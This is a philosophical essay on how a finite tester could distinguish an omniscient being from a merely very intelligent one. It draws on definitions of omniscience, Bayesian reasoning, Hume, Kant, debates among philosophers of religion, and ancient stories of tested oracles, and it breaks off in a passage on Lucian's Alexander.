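# How a finite agent could tell an omniscient being from a very intelligent one

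## Knowing everything, knowing more, and reasoning better

Omniscience is knowing everything. Philosophers of religion have mostly treated it as an attribute of God, and asked whether the idea is coherent and whether it is compatible with human freedom. A different question is how someone with limited knowledge could recognise an omniscient being, if one existed and answered questions.

A tester with ordinary limits can ask another agent, the being, any question. The being answers everything, and the tester has to judge from its answers and conduct whether it is omniscient or only very intelligent.

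The tester might reach any of three conclusions. The weakest is that the being does some tasks better than she does, such as multiplying quickly or playing chess. A stronger one is that it knows things she does not, and the strongest is that it knows everything. Evidence for one of these can be poor evidence for the next. A pocket calculator is better than an accountant at long division, but it holds no information about the accountant's clients. The second conclusion, taken loosely, is nearly worthless because it is true of almost any pair of people. The tester's neighbour, for example, knows what he had for breakfast when she does not. The conclusion becomes interesting only when she specifies a set of questions and defines "knowing more".

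### What omniscience requires

On the usual definition, a being is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. *Omniscience*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two variants. The first adds that the being knows of every false proposition that it is false. This changes nothing, because if a proposition is false, it is true that it is false. The second adds that the being believes no falsehoods, which makes a difference only if a mind could know something and also believe its denial. *Omniscience and Divine Foreknowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports an argument by the philosopher Edward Wierenga that an omniscient mind could not, because it would deduce every proposition from the contradiction and so believe everything. It is safest to define omniscience as both knowing every true proposition and believing no false one. A tester can then show that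 a being is not omniscient by finding either a false belief or a gap in its knowledge.

Some theists require more than plain omniscience. An infallible being could not possibly hold a false belief, and an essentially omniscient being could not possibly lack omniscience. Essential omniscience implies infallibility, but the converse is false. A being that believed that two and two make four, and could believe nothing else, would be infallible but know almost nothing. Both properties concern what could have happened, and a tester sees only what does happen, so she has even less hope of observing them than of observing plain omniscience.

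Other philosophers accept weaker definitions of omniscience, often because of questions about knowing the future. Richard Swinburne holds that omniscience does not include foreknowledge of free actions. Bruce Langtry counts a being as omniscient even if it fails to know some truths, provided that the reason is not a defect or limitation in its own cognitive capacities. Yujin Nagasawa allows a perfect being to miss some truths if knowing them all would make it less powerful or less benevolent. Comparative definitions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts by strength, require that no actual being knows more, that no possible being could know more, or that no other being could know as much. A last group defines omniscience by cognitive power, whether or not the being uses it.

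The choice among these definitions determines what counts as failing a test. Suppose the tester asks which hand she will raise in a minute, and the being replies that it does not know because she has not yet chosen. If there is already a truth about which hand she will raise, the being is not omniscient on the usual definition, though it may be on Swinburne's. If omniscience is defined as the power to know, even ignorance of yesterday's weather would not rule it out. If it requires only that no other being knows more, an omniscient being could be ignorant of a great deal.

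Norman Kretzmann argued in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that some knowledge is available only in the first person. Jones, in hospital with amnesia, can know "I am in the hospital" without knowing that Jones is in the hospital, and on Kretzmann's view nobody else can know what Jones knows in this way. If he is right, every tester knows something that the being does not. Wierenga has suggested defining omniscience so that a being must know what is true from every perspective but need have first-person knowledge only from its own. A being could then be omniscient without having the tester's first-person knowledge.

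The philosopher Patrick Grim argues in *Problems with Omniscience* that no being could satisfy the unrestricted definition of omniscience, because no set contains all truths. Suppose we have a set of truths and choose one truth. For each subset, there is a different truth, either that the subset contains the chosen truth or that it does not. By Cantor's theorem, a set always has more subsets than members, so there are more truths than the set contains.

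Plantinga and Grim (1993) debated this argument in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*. Plantinga accepted that there is no set of all truths but denied that a knower needs one. He thought we can sensibly say that every proposition is either true or not true without first gathering the propositions into a set. If Grim's reasoning shows that we can't, he argued, the problem is general and not specific to omniscience. Grim restated the argument using properties and relations instead of sets, and Plantinga rejected one of the premises. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, claims that the argument is unsound because being a truth is not a legitimate sortal property (roughly, one that picks out a kind of thing that can be counted).

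If Grim is right, the tester can rule out omniscience before she asks the being anything. She still won't know how much it does know, or whether she could ever ask it a question it would get wrong. Cantor's theorem doesn't prevent a being from knowing every fact about the order of a pack of cards. Grim would refuse to call such limited knowledge omniscience, and he is correct on the classical definition, but the tester has the same practical question whatever the knowledge is called.

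### Knowing more

Counting known facts is a bad way to measure who knows more. Habgood-Coote (2022), in *Knowing More (About Questions)*, lists the difficulties: there are infinitely many propositions to count, it is hard to say where one ends and another begins, and two people can know the same number of propositions while one knows far more that matters to the question.

A die gives a clearer measure of who knows more. Someone has rolled it under a cup. Ann knows only whether the face is odd or even, and Ben knows the face. Ann can sort the six outcomes into two groups, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}, so she can tell a 1 from a 2 but not from a 3. Ben can tell all six apart. He knows more about the die because he can make every distinction Ann can, and some that she cannot.

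Baltag and Smets (2021) use a precise version of this idea in *Learning What Others Know*. There, $[s]_a$ is the set of possibilities that agent $a$ cannot rule out when $s$ is the truth. Then $b$ knows at least as much as $a$ when $[s]_b \subseteq [s]_a$, that is, when every possibility still open for $b$ is still open for $a$. If the die shows 1, Ben is left with {1} and Ann with {1, 3, 5}. Whichever face is up, Ben has only one possibility left, which is the fewest an agent can have. He is, so to speak, omniscient about the die, and no being, however intelligent, could know more than he does about which face is up.

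Many pairs of agents cannot be ranked this way. Cora knows only whether the face is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). If the die shows 1, she is left with {1, 2, 3} and Ann with {1, 3, 5}, and neither set contains the other. On Habgood-Coote's own measure, one person knows more than another about a question if her knowledge rules out more of its possible complete answers. Ann and Cora each rule out three, so they tie. By Baltag and Smets's measure they are incomparable, which seems the more useful result for a tester because each could teach the other something. Luck can also affect the comparison. Dan knows only whether the face is a six, so he has one possibility left if it is a six and five if it is a two, while Ann has three either way. To exclude luck, the comparison has to hold whatever the outcome. One agent then knows more than another, on a stated set of questions, if it can tell apart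 all the possibilities that the other can tell apart, and some that the other cannot. People rarely stand in this relation on every topic. As Treanor remarks, you know more than I do about some topics, and I know more than you about others.

An agent may be unable to tell that somebody else knows more. Baltag and Smets (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge*, give the example of a penny and a quarter in a closed box. Everyone knows that the coins are not both tails. Alice knows how the penny lies and Bob knows how the quarter lies, and each knows this about the other. Suppose the penny is tails and the quarter heads. Alice can work out both coins, so she knows more than Bob. But for all Bob knows, the penny is heads too, in which case Alice would be as unsure of the quarter as he is of the penny, and neither would know more than the other. Bob therefore cannot tell that Alice knows more than he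 does, though he can tell that she knows something he does not. Baltag and Smets prove a general result for agents who always know what they know and what they don't. If one such agent does not know everything that another knows, the first is aware of this.

I think this should encourage the tester only about the weakest version of the claim.

 

When a tester is unsure whether the being has peeked at a coin, she can still know that it knows something she does not, because it knows whether it peeked. This is true even if it never looked at the coin.

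### Access and inference

The agents in these models know every logical consequence of what they know. Real agents don't, which is why intelligence matters. Access means having information about a fact, however one came by it, and inference means working out what follows from that information. An agent may be ignorant of a fact because it lacks access, or because it has access but hasn't made the inference.

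If a tester shuffles a pack thoroughly and deals one card face down, no one can work out by reasoning which card it is. Given only what the tester can see, the best reasoner in the world assigns each of the 52 cards a probability of 1/52, and so does a beginner. In chess, by contrast, both players see the whole board and know the rules, which together determine whether White can force mate. A player who cannot tell already has every fact she needs about the position, and lacks only the time or skill to work out the answer.

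Most questions outside games require both access to facts and inference from them. A doctor's diagnosis depends on the test results and on how well the doctor interprets them. A very intelligent being reasons better than the tester but may have access to no more facts than she does, whereas an omniscient being knows the answer whether it depends on access or inference. Questions about hidden facts are therefore the natural way to look for a difference between them, although a sharp reasoner can infer a surprising amount from a small clue, such as a scuffed corner on the back of the card.

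Theologians have disagreed about whether an omniscient God would know things by inference. Aquinas held that God does not derive conclusions from premises, while George Mavrodes conjectured that all of God's knowledge is inferential. The definition of omniscience is compatible with both views, since it concerns which truths a being knows and not how it came to know them. The tester cannot tell from an answer how the being reached it, either. A being that correctly announces a forced mate in chess may have calculated it or looked the position up in a book.

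### A mind of unknown extent

The tester's problem resembles the older problem of other minds, which *Other Minds* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as the question of how anyone can justify believing that other beings have thoughts and feelings at all. The entry separates a "thick" doubt, on which everyone else might be an automaton, from a "thin" everyday doubt about what another person is thinking or feeling. The tester grants that the being has a mind, and it tells her freely what it thinks, so she has neither doubt. She is unsure how far its knowledge extends. Even if she could read all of its beliefs, she would still have to find out which were true.

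One of the two standard replies to the problem of other minds is John Stuart Mill's argument from analogy. He reasoned that other people have bodies like his and behave as he does when he has feelings, so they probably have feelings too. The tester has never been omniscient, so she has no such case of her own to start from. The other reply is an argument to the best explanation, on which it is rational to believe in other minds because they explain behaviour better than any rival hypothesis. Robert Pargetter claimed that this argument has the advantage of supporting belief in minds quite unlike one's own, which the tester needs. But "it knows everything" and "it knows a great deal" will often explain the same answers equally well.

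The tester can check what the being says about a card by turning it over. In this respect she is better off than the philosopher who worries about other minds. Critics of the argument from analogy objected that nobody could ever check its conclusion, since nobody can have another person's experiences.

### Marking the answers

Suppose the agent tests the being with questions, as a teacher tests a pupil. If she already knows the answer to a question, a right reply shows only that the being knows it too, and if she doesn't, she cannot tell whether the reply is right. Teachers rarely face this checking dilemma, because they usually know more than their pupils.

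The dilemma overlooks that the tester can sometimes check a reply to a question she couldn't answer herself. She cannot name the face-down card now, but she can check the being's reply a minute later, once it is turned over. Some answers are also far easier to check than to find, such as the factors of a large number, which she need only multiply together. The dilemma still holds for questions whose answers she can neither find nor recognise as right, now or later.

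Even when the agent can check an answer, she still has to weigh it as evidence. She can do this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose the being correctly names a face-down card as the seven of clubs. If it has access to the card and means to answer truthfully (the definition of omniscience doesn't guarantee truthfulness), the probability of a right answer is 1. If it is guessing, the probability is 1/52. The likelihood ratio is therefore 52 in favour of access.

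The tester updates her opinion by multiplying her earlier odds by this number. If she first thought access was a thousand times less probable than guessing, her odds move from 1 : 1000 to 52 : 1000, a probability of about 5 per cent. A second right answer, after she reshuffles the full pack, multiplies the odds by 52 again, to 2704 : 1000, or about 73 per cent.

The same two cards can't help the tester distinguish an omniscient being from one that merely saw them. Either being, answering truthfully, names both cards with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the tester's odds between those two hypotheses don't change. This is one reason why even many right answers may not prove omniscience.

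## Why a finite run of right answers does not prove omniscience

A finite run of right answers proves only that the being could answer those questions. But if a being names a thousand cards correctly and then answers questions about chemistry and Hittite grammar without error, the tester will be tempted to conclude that it knows everything. Philosophers of religion have long argued about a similar inference. One popular argument for God infers a mind without limits from the order of the world, of which people have seen only a finite part.

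### Crediting a cause with no more than its effects

David Hume objected to this step in section XI of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), in a speech that a friend delivers on behalf of Epicurus. The friend argues that when we infer a cause from an effect, we may credit the cause only with the qualities it needed to produce that effect. If a ten-ounce body rises in one pan of a scale, the weight in the other pan must exceed ten ounces, but we have no reason to think it exceeds a hundred. Someone who has seen a picture by Zeuxis can tell that he could paint, but not whether he was also a sculptor or an architect.

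A thousand right answers about cards don't show how the being would do with a million cards, and they show even less about how well it knows chemistry.

Hume, speaking as himself, then objects to his friend that we can infer more from an effect than what is in front of us. If we saw a half-finished building surrounded by bricks and mortar, we would infer that it had a builder and would soon be finished. From one human footprint on a beach, we infer a second foot. The friend answers that we can do so only because we already have experience of builders and feet. Considered alone, the footprint proves only that something of that shape made it. The friend adds that God belongs to no species anyone has observed, so nobody can infer his other attributes by analogy. The tester is in much the same position, since she has never met an omniscient being and doesn't know what else usually comes with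 the ability to name cards correctly.

In a note to the same passage, Hume goes further and claims that when we know a cause only by its effects, we can't infer any new effects from it, even ones of the same kind. Taken literally, this means that after a thousand right answers about cards, the tester would have no grounds to expect a right answer about the next card. That seems too strict, because she has seen questions followed by right answers a thousand times, and by the end of the section Hume himself treats repeated conjunction as the proper ground for inference. His rule is much more plausible when she moves from cards to subjects she has never tested the being on.

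In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (published posthumously in 1779), the character Philo tells his opponent Cleanthes that anyone who argues from effects to God must "renounce all claim to infinity" in God's attributes, and must also give up the claim that God is perfect. A peasant who had heard only one poem, the *Aeneid*, could not say whether it was faultless or how it ranked among poems. Philo also doubts that we can credit the workman with all the excellence of the work. We may admire the carpenter who built a fine ship until we find that he copied a design that others had improved over many generations. Or many people may have built the ship together. The being's answers might likewise come from a library that it copies, or from a panel of specialists who know nothing of one another's fields.

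Kant made a related criticism in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) of what he called the physico-theological proof, the argument from the order and apparent purpose of nature. He respected the argument but thought it could establish at most a very great architect who worked with existing material, not an all-sufficient creator. He noted that words like "very great" and "immeasurable" describe an object relative to the observer, so they may apply because the object is large or because the observer is small. A beginner at chess who loses to a good club player and then to the world champion may find both immeasurably strong. Kant argued that to get from a very great author to one with every perfection, defenders of the proof abandon experience and argue from concepts alone.

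Kant returned to the problem in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), this time with God speaking directly to a man. Kant held that the man could never know that it was God, because nobody can take in the infinite through the senses. But he could sometimes know that it was not God, if the voice ordered him to break the moral law, as in Kant's example of the command to Abraham to kill his son. Similarly, one sincere false answer shows that a being is not omniscient, but a being could give any finite number of right answers without being omniscient.

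### A rival that is almost never wrong

Right answers might still make omniscience very probable without entailing it. How probable depends on the rival hypothesis. Suppose the questions are independent of one another, and the rival gives the right answer to each with probability $q$. An omniscient being that answers truthfully gets all $n$ questions right with probability 1, and the rival does so with probability $q^n$. The likelihood ratio in favour of omniscience is therefore

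$$\frac{1}{q^n}.$$

| Right answers in a row | Rival right 90% of the time | Rival right 99.9% of the time | Rival right 99.9999% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 38,000 | 1.1 | 1.0001 |
| 1,000 | over $10^{45}$ | 2.7 | 1.001 |
| 3,000 | over $10^{137}$ | 20 | 1.003 |

A hundred right answers are plenty to practically rule out a being that is wrong one time in ten. But an omniscient being is only 2.7 times as likely to give a thousand right answers as a being that is wrong once in a thousand. A tester who began by thinking these two equally probable should now give omniscience a probability of about 73 per cent. Three thousand right answers would raise it to 95 per cent. If the alternative is a being that errs once in a million, the same three thousand answers leave the probability of omniscience at almost exactly 50 per cent.

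She can ask more questions, but to reach a ratio of 20 she needs roughly three divided by the rival's error rate. For a rival that errs once in a million, that is three million questions, which would take nearly six years at one a minute without stopping. Even then, a rival that errs once in a billion would explain the record almost as well as omniscience does, with a ratio of 1.003. However many questions she asks, there are possible rivals with error rates too low for her record to count much against them.

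A different calculation seems to give a far more encouraging answer. Instead of picking one rival, the tester considers all of them. She gives perfect accuracy a probability of 1 per cent and spreads the other 99 per cent evenly over every accuracy from 0 to 1. The average probability of $n$ right answers, over the evenly spread part, is

$$\int_0^1 q^n\,dq = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

After 999 right answers this is 1/1000. The probability of perfect accuracy is now

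$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.91.$$

A run of 999 right answers can raise the probability that a being is omniscient from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent, but a similar run raises it very little if the alternative is a being that errs once in a million answers.

The two calculations differ because of what the tester believed beforehand. She spread her probability evenly, giving as much to accuracies between 40 and 50 per cent as to those between 90 and 100 per cent. Nearly all the hypotheses she was comparing with perfection were therefore poor ones, and the record quickly eliminated them. She gave only about a tenth of one per cent to accuracies above 99.9 per cent but short of perfect. So before hearing any answers she already thought perfection ten times as probable as near-perfection, and the final odds of about ten to one largely reflect that opinion.

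Suppose she gives 1 per cent to perfect accuracy, 1 per cent to a near-perfect accuracy of 99.9999 per cent, and spreads the remaining 98 per cent evenly as before. After 999 right answers, perfect and near-perfect accuracy each have a probability of about 48 per cent. A million right answers would raise the probability of perfect accuracy to only about 73 per cent. If she instead spreads the whole 100 per cent evenly, perfect accuracy is a single point on a continuous line, so its probability is 0 and stays at 0 however many right answers she hears. She will still be very confident about the next answer, because Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1000/1001 that it will be right after 999 right answers.

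The 91 per cent applies only to questions of the kind she has been asking. The calculation treats each question as a random draw from one pool, with a single accuracy for the whole pool. If the pool contains only multiplication problems, she learns only how accurate the being is at multiplication. Even if the pool covers every subject she can think of, it can include only questions whose answers she can check. That excludes, for instance, what an unrecorded Neanderthal dreamed on a particular night, most questions about uncomputable matters, and everything for which she has no concepts. A being that was right about everything she could check and ignorant of all the rest would do as well as an omniscient one, however many questions she asked.

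The tester can also make mistakes in marking. If she wrongly marks one right answer in a thousand as an error, an omniscient being has only about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score on 3,000 questions. A being that does get a perfect score might have been giving the answers she expected, including the wrong ones. The tester should therefore recheck an apparent error before she rejects omniscience, and she should also question her marking when she finds no errors.

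### Whether unlimited knowledge is the simpler hypothesis

Since the answers cannot separate omniscience from its closest rivals, the tester's conclusion depends heavily on how probable each seemed at the start. Richard Swinburne has argued, most fully in *The Existence of God* (1979), that a person with unlimited power and knowledge is a simpler hypothesis than a person with some particular large but limited amount of them, and that simpler hypotheses deserve higher prior probabilities. The unlimited hypothesis avoids the question of why a limit lies just where it does. He compares this with scientists' preference for an infinite speed over some particular enormous one when the data allowed either.

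If Swinburne is right, the tester may give perfect accuracy a share of probability without giving one to an accuracy of 99.9999 per cent. The 91 per cent would then reflect a reasonable judgement about simplicity. Hume's rule would also need amending, because a cause with no limit could be a better guess than one just sufficient to produce the effect.

The tester has to compare omniscience with all the hypotheses of limited knowledge combined. Suppose she considers ten thousand such hypotheses equally probable, and omniscience a hundred times as probable as any one of them. She should then give omniscience a probability of only about 1 per cent, and limited knowledge 99 per cent, even though omniscience is by far the most probable single hypothesis. If the answers fit all of these hypotheses equally well, the probabilities stay the same.

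Swinburne was also looking for an ultimate explanation of the universe, one with no further cause. The being under test may have had parents, teachers or a library, which would explain the limits of its knowledge, just as a doctor's training explains the limits of hers. Philo makes a comparable point about economy in the *Dialogues*. He agrees that we shouldn't multiply causes without need, and that if we had already proved that one deity had every attribute required to make the universe, we wouldn't need to suppose another. But we can't use that principle to decide whether one being has all those attributes.

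Simplicity has a mixed record in cases like Swinburne's. Many people supposed that light travelled instantaneously until Ole Rømer's work on the eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons in 1676 gave evidence of a finite speed. The simpler hypothesis was reasonable but wrong, and astronomers found this out because they had an observation that could distinguish it from the alternative. The tester has no observation that could distinguish omniscience from its nearest rivals.

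Swinburne's own account of omniscience excludes foreknowledge of free actions. This exception seems to make the hypothesis less simple. Swinburne can answer that it needs no further explanation, because knowing free actions in advance is logically impossible. That answer depends on his view of free will, which many theists reject.

### Whether anything could be evidence

So far the tester's evidence has been too weak. In *Evil is not evidence*, Almeida (2022) argues that for one kind of omniscient being, the traditional God, there could be only trivial evidence. This God would be omniscient, omnipotent and morally perfect in every possible world, that is, in every way things could have been.

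The argument uses the logic S5, which most philosophers accept as the logic of metaphysical necessity. In S5, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so a God of this kind exists either in every possible world or in none. One state of affairs entails another if there is no possible world where the first holds without the second. So if God exists in every possible world, every state of affairs entails that God exists, and if God exists in none, every state of affairs entails that God doesn't. Almeida concludes that God's existence has the same probability on any evidence, either 1 or 0.

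On Almeida's argument, if God exists, then any state of affairs is conclusive evidence for God, including an earthquake or Hume's having scratched his finger. Three thousand right answers would be no better evidence than the scratched finger. Almeida calls such evidence trivial because no one can tell which way it points without already knowing whether God exists. He also infers that agnosticism is impossible, since any probability between 0 and 1 leads to a contradiction. If so, a tester would be mistaken to start by giving such a God a probability of 1 per cent.

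Bass (2023), in *Evil is still evidence*, accepts Almeida's derivations in S5 but rejects his account of evidence. Bass objects that if the argument worked for God, it would work for anything that is necessary if true. On the usual view, it is necessary that Hesperus (the evening star) and Phosphorus (the morning star) are the same planet, yet astronomers discovered this by watching the sky. The argument would even rule out evidence for ordinary facts. If Bass's companion Tilly is a dog, then in S5 it is a necessary truth that she could be a dog. Bass argues that if nothing can be evidence for a necessary truth, then nobody has good evidence that Tilly is a dog.

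Bass argues that the error is to assume that evidence can support a necessary truth only by entailing it. Euclid's postulates entail the trillionth decimal digit of pi, but someone who doesn't know the digit should still give a probability of 0.1 to its being a 3, because she can't use an entailment she hasn't worked out. Bass proposes comparing how probable an observation would be under each hypothesis instead. If Clark Kent is Superman, then he is necessarily Superman. But if careful observers never find the two together over a long period, this favours the hypothesis that they are one man, because it is more probable if they are one man than if they are two.

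Almeida answers that Hesperus is a poor comparison because the planet might never have existed, and his argument concerns only things that exist necessarily, like God and numbers. If Superman existed necessarily, the identity would have a probability of 1 or 0 from the start, and it could not make any observation more or less probable. But because Almeida applies the argument to numbers, he would have to accept that a computer's printout is no evidence about a digit of pi. It is easier to believe that his probabilities describe a reasoner who is never unsure of a necessary truth. Testers are often unsure of such truths and need a way to weigh evidence about them.

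*Entailment Is Not Evidence* (2025), a later reply to Almeida in the journal *Sophia*, points out that a necessary truth follows from any claim, which logicians have long regarded as a paradox of this kind of implication. The article argues that even if the inference is valid, it gives no evidence for the conclusion. It also argues that theists should not welcome Almeida's result. His argument would remove evil as evidence against God, but it would also make apparent design, and even direct experience of God, worthless as evidence.

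The tester doesn't need to settle most of this dispute. A being that happens to know everything, but might have known less, is neither necessary nor impossible in Almeida's sense, so evidence about it works in the ordinary way. Even if the tester were certain that the traditional God exists, she would still have to find out whether the being answering her questions was God.

### Hiders

An omniscient being would know that it is omniscient, since that would be one of the truths. In an earlier essay, Robert Bass argues that no being could know this about itself, and therefore that no being is omniscient. At first he sets God aside and considers Todd, an otherwise ordinary person who supposedly knows every fact about the present state of the world.

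Bass then introduces "hiders", beings that can conceal their existence perfectly from everyone else. If a hider is hiding, there is a fact Todd doesn't know. Suppose instead that there are no hiders and Todd believes there are none. Things would have seemed the same to him if one had been hiding, so Bass considers him right only by luck. Philosophers broadly agree that a lucky true belief is not knowledge. Todd can know that there are no hiders only if he knows that hiders are impossible.

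Nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of a hider, a being that can hide from all others, as there is in the idea of a round square. If someone suggests that the contradiction lies too deep for us to find, Bass replies that one could say the same about omniscience. Some other fact might still make hiders impossible, such as the existence of a "finder" from whom nothing could hide. But Todd could not know that a finder existed without first knowing that there were no hiders.

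Bass doubts that Todd simply sees, without an argument, that hiders are impossible. People recognise a friend across a campus by his profile and walk without inferring anything, but they are sometimes wrong. If Todd's method were also only generally reliable, he could be wrong about hiders. Besides, if hiders are impossible, there should be a proof of this, and an omniscient being would have it.

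God could rule out hiders if he knew that nothing exists unless he made it, since he would also know that he made none. But on the traditional view God himself exists without having been made, so he cannot assume that nothing else does. He might have a proof that only one being can exist uncreated. Or the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the idea of a greatest possible being, might be sound, in which case an omniscient being exists and there can be no hiders.

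Bass objects to both suggestions by raising what he calls the identification problem. A being, the Arguer, could read a flawless proof that an omniscient being exists, but the proof wouldn't show that the Arguer is that being. The Arguer might remember an infinite past and yet have always depended on some other, hidden being. It cannot identify itself by its power either, because even if it has always got its way, it may never have attempted anything too difficult, or it may have had secret help. According to Bass, every attribute that might identify the Arguer as God raises the same problem.

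Some theists will reply that hiders are impossible after all. They distinguish narrow logical possibility, which means roughly that our formal systems can't derive a contradiction from an idea, from broad possibility, which means that the idea would have been true if things had gone some other way or is true as things are. Hiders may be possible only in the narrow sense, and Bass accepts that he has not shown otherwise. Hiders and omniscience can't both be broadly possible, and he knows of no proof that would settle which is. He answers that the identification problem remains. An Arguer who knew that hiders were impossible would know that there could be an omniscient being, but would still need some reason to think that it was omniscient itself.

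The argument depends heavily on what knowledge requires. Bass allows that Susan can know it is raining even though she can't rule out that a film crew has staged the rain. A theist could ask why God can't know, by a similarly relaxed standard, that there are no hiders. Bass replies that hiders are special because, by definition, no other being could tell whether they were there. But the theist may deny that God learns things by telling one appearance from another. William Alston suggested that God has no beliefs, only an immediate awareness of every truth. If only an omniscient being could have that awareness, God would not be right by luck, even if he had no argument for his omniscience. Bass would ask how God could tell this awareness from a perfect imitation. Bass and the theist disagree about whether knowing something requires being able to make that distinction.

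The tester need not settle it, because she has only the being's answers to go on, and her case is closer to Todd's than to Alston's God. She can conclude more modestly that a being may know a great deal, never have caught itself in an error, and sincerely but wrongly believe that it is omniscient. Bass adds in a note that hiding may come in degrees. Martians might detect things that no human can, Jupiterians might detect things that no Martian can, and so on without end. Then there would be no greatest possible knowledge, just as there is no largest whole number, and a being that could see everything hidden from humans might be as wrong to think its knowledge complete as humans would be.

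### What the being says about itself

The tester might ask the being whether it is omniscient. An omniscient being that answers truthfully will say yes, but so will some honest beings that know a great deal and overestimate themselves. If she thinks half of the most knowledgeable but limited beings would make this mistake, a "yes" gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of omniscience, compared with 52 in favour of access when the being named a single card. Asking again won't help, because a sincerely mistaken being will repeat its mistake.

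Other replies are more informative if they are sincere. If the being says it isn't omniscient, it isn't, because an omniscient being would have no false beliefs about itself. The same holds if it says it doesn't know. An honest being could also name specific limits, such as being unable to read a card inside a lead box, and the tester could then check whether its answers fail there.

The being may lie, and an omniscient liar would know which of its lies the tester could catch. Suppose it deliberately gives a false answer to one question in a thousand, chosen at random. Its record will look exactly like that of an honest being that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and the likelihood ratio between the two will be 1 however many questions the tester asks. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the being lacks knowledge, and an omniscient being could easily pass for a merely clever one.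 Even a perfect lie detector would establish only that the being believed its answers, which could still be mistaken.

Traditional theists answer that their God is morally perfect as well as omniscient, and so would not deceive us. Some of them, known as sceptical theists, respond to the problem of evil by denying that we can judge whether God has good reasons for permitting terrible suffering, because those reasons may be beyond our understanding. Erik Wielenberg argued in *Sceptical theism and divine lies* (2010) that God may equally have reasons beyond our understanding for lying to us. If so, sceptical theists cannot claim to know anything for which they have only God's word.

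A theist could reply that lying, unlike permitting harm, is wrong whatever the reasons for it, as Kant believed. Others think a lie can be right, for instance when a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding, and on their view a perfectly good being might sometimes lie. Either way, the tester would have to know the being was perfectly good before she could rely on its honesty, and a long run of good conduct is finite evidence too.

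## Hidden facts and predictions as tests of access

The tester can check for access by asking about something that reasoning can't reveal, such as the order of a shuffled pack of cards in her drawer. Two ancient stories describe kings who set tests of this kind and considered how someone might cheat.

### The oracles and the dream

According to Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation), Croesus, king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, decided to test the oracles before asking them whether he should attack Persia. He sent messengers to seven oracles, including Delphi in Greece and Ammon in Libya. On the hundredth day after leaving Sardis, his capital, they were to ask what Croesus was doing, write down the reply and bring it home. He chose what to do only after they had gone. When the day came, he cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze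 lid. The priestess at Delphi replied in verse that she could smell a tortoise boiling with lamb's flesh, with bronze below and bronze above.

The messengers could not have given the secret away, because Croesus had not yet thought of it when they left. No runner could have carried the news from Sardis to Delphi in a day. Croesus also chose an act that, according to Herodotus, "no conjecture could discover". Written replies made it harder for the messengers to improve an answer from memory, although a dishonest messenger could have written his after he got home. Asking seven oracles let Croesus compare them, but it also made a lucky guess more likely. If each oracle had one chance in a thousand of guessing correctly, the probability that at least one would do so was about 0.7 per cent.

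Croesus accepted Delphi's answer and believed that the oracle of Amphiaraus had also answered correctly, though Herodotus found no record of its reply. No one reports what the other five oracles replied. Herodotus wrote about a century later, and the people at Delphi had an interest in repeating the story, so a modern reader has much weaker evidence than Croesus had.

Nebuchadnezzar, king of Babylon, set a different test in the second chapter of *Daniel*, in the edition of the US Catholic bishops (USCCB). He had a disturbing dream and ordered his diviners, on pain of death, to tell him the dream and its meaning. They twice asked him to describe the dream first. He refused, accused them of plotting to deceive him, and said if they could tell him the dream, he would be sure they could interpret it. They protested that only the gods could do this. Daniel, a Judean exile, asked for time and learned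 the dream in a vision at night. He described a statue with a golden head and feet of iron and clay, and said it stood for a series of kingdoms.

The king could check whether someone had described his dream correctly, but he would not live to check an interpretation about kingdoms far in the future, which anyone could have invented. Croesus likewise used a question whose answer he could check to decide whom to trust on one he couldn't. That inference is the weak step in both stories, because a being that can see dreams may not know what they mean, and one that can see into a kitchen in Sardis may know nothing about wars. When Croesus then asked about attacking Persia, Delphi told him that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked, and his own empire fell.

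Another fault in Nebuchadnezzar's test is that the only record of the right answer was his memory. A frightened man who hears a confident description of a magnificent statue may come to remember dreaming of it. Croesus, by contrast, could have shown his cauldron to a witness. Daniel also told the king that he was no wiser than anyone else and that God had revealed the dream to him. If so, Daniel passed the test by relaying what another being knew.

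### Random bits

Neither king could say how improbable a lucky guess was. The tester can, if she tosses a coin $k$ times out of sight and asks the being for the whole sequence of heads and tails. There are $2^k$ possible sequences, all equally probable, so a being with no access to the coin names the right one with probability

$$2^{-k}.$$

A being that has no access to the results of 20 coin tosses has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of guessing them all correctly, however intelligent it is. The tester should use a real coin, since people who invent a "random" sequence tend to switch between heads and tails too often, and a clever being could use that pattern to improve its guesses.

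She can also give credit for a near miss. Of the 1,048,576 possible predictions for 20 tosses, 211 have at most two errors (one with no errors, 20 with one and 190 with two), so a guesser will get at least 18 right about once in 5,000 attempts. A being that does so repeatedly probably has some access to the coin, perhaps a blurred view of it.

Calling all 20 tosses correctly is about a million times as probable if the being has access to the sequence as if it is guessing, but that access need not come from an extraordinary power. Suppose that before the test the tester thought there was one chance in a thousand that someone had leaked the sequence, and one in a million that the being could see through walls. After 20 right answers, she should give the leak a probability of about 99.8 per cent. After 40, the figure is 99.9 per cent. The extra tosses make luck even less credible, but a leak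 and the ability to see through walls would both produce a perfect score, so she needs better secrecy to tell them apart.

### Leaks, signals and fast messengers

In the second century AD, a prophet called Alexander ran a profitable oracle on the Black Sea coast, where he spoke for a snake god named Glycon. According to Lucian's *Alexander* (1925 translation), clients wrote their questions on scrolls and sealed them, and Alexander returned each scroll, apparently unopened, with an answer on the outside. He had either melted the wax under the seal with a hot needle or made a copy of the seal from a cast. He also had agents in Rome who told him what clients were going to ask before their messengers arrived. The clients took his knowledge of their questions as evidence of omniscience. Lucian reports that they wondered how he could have known the questions unless there was "really some god that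 knew everything".

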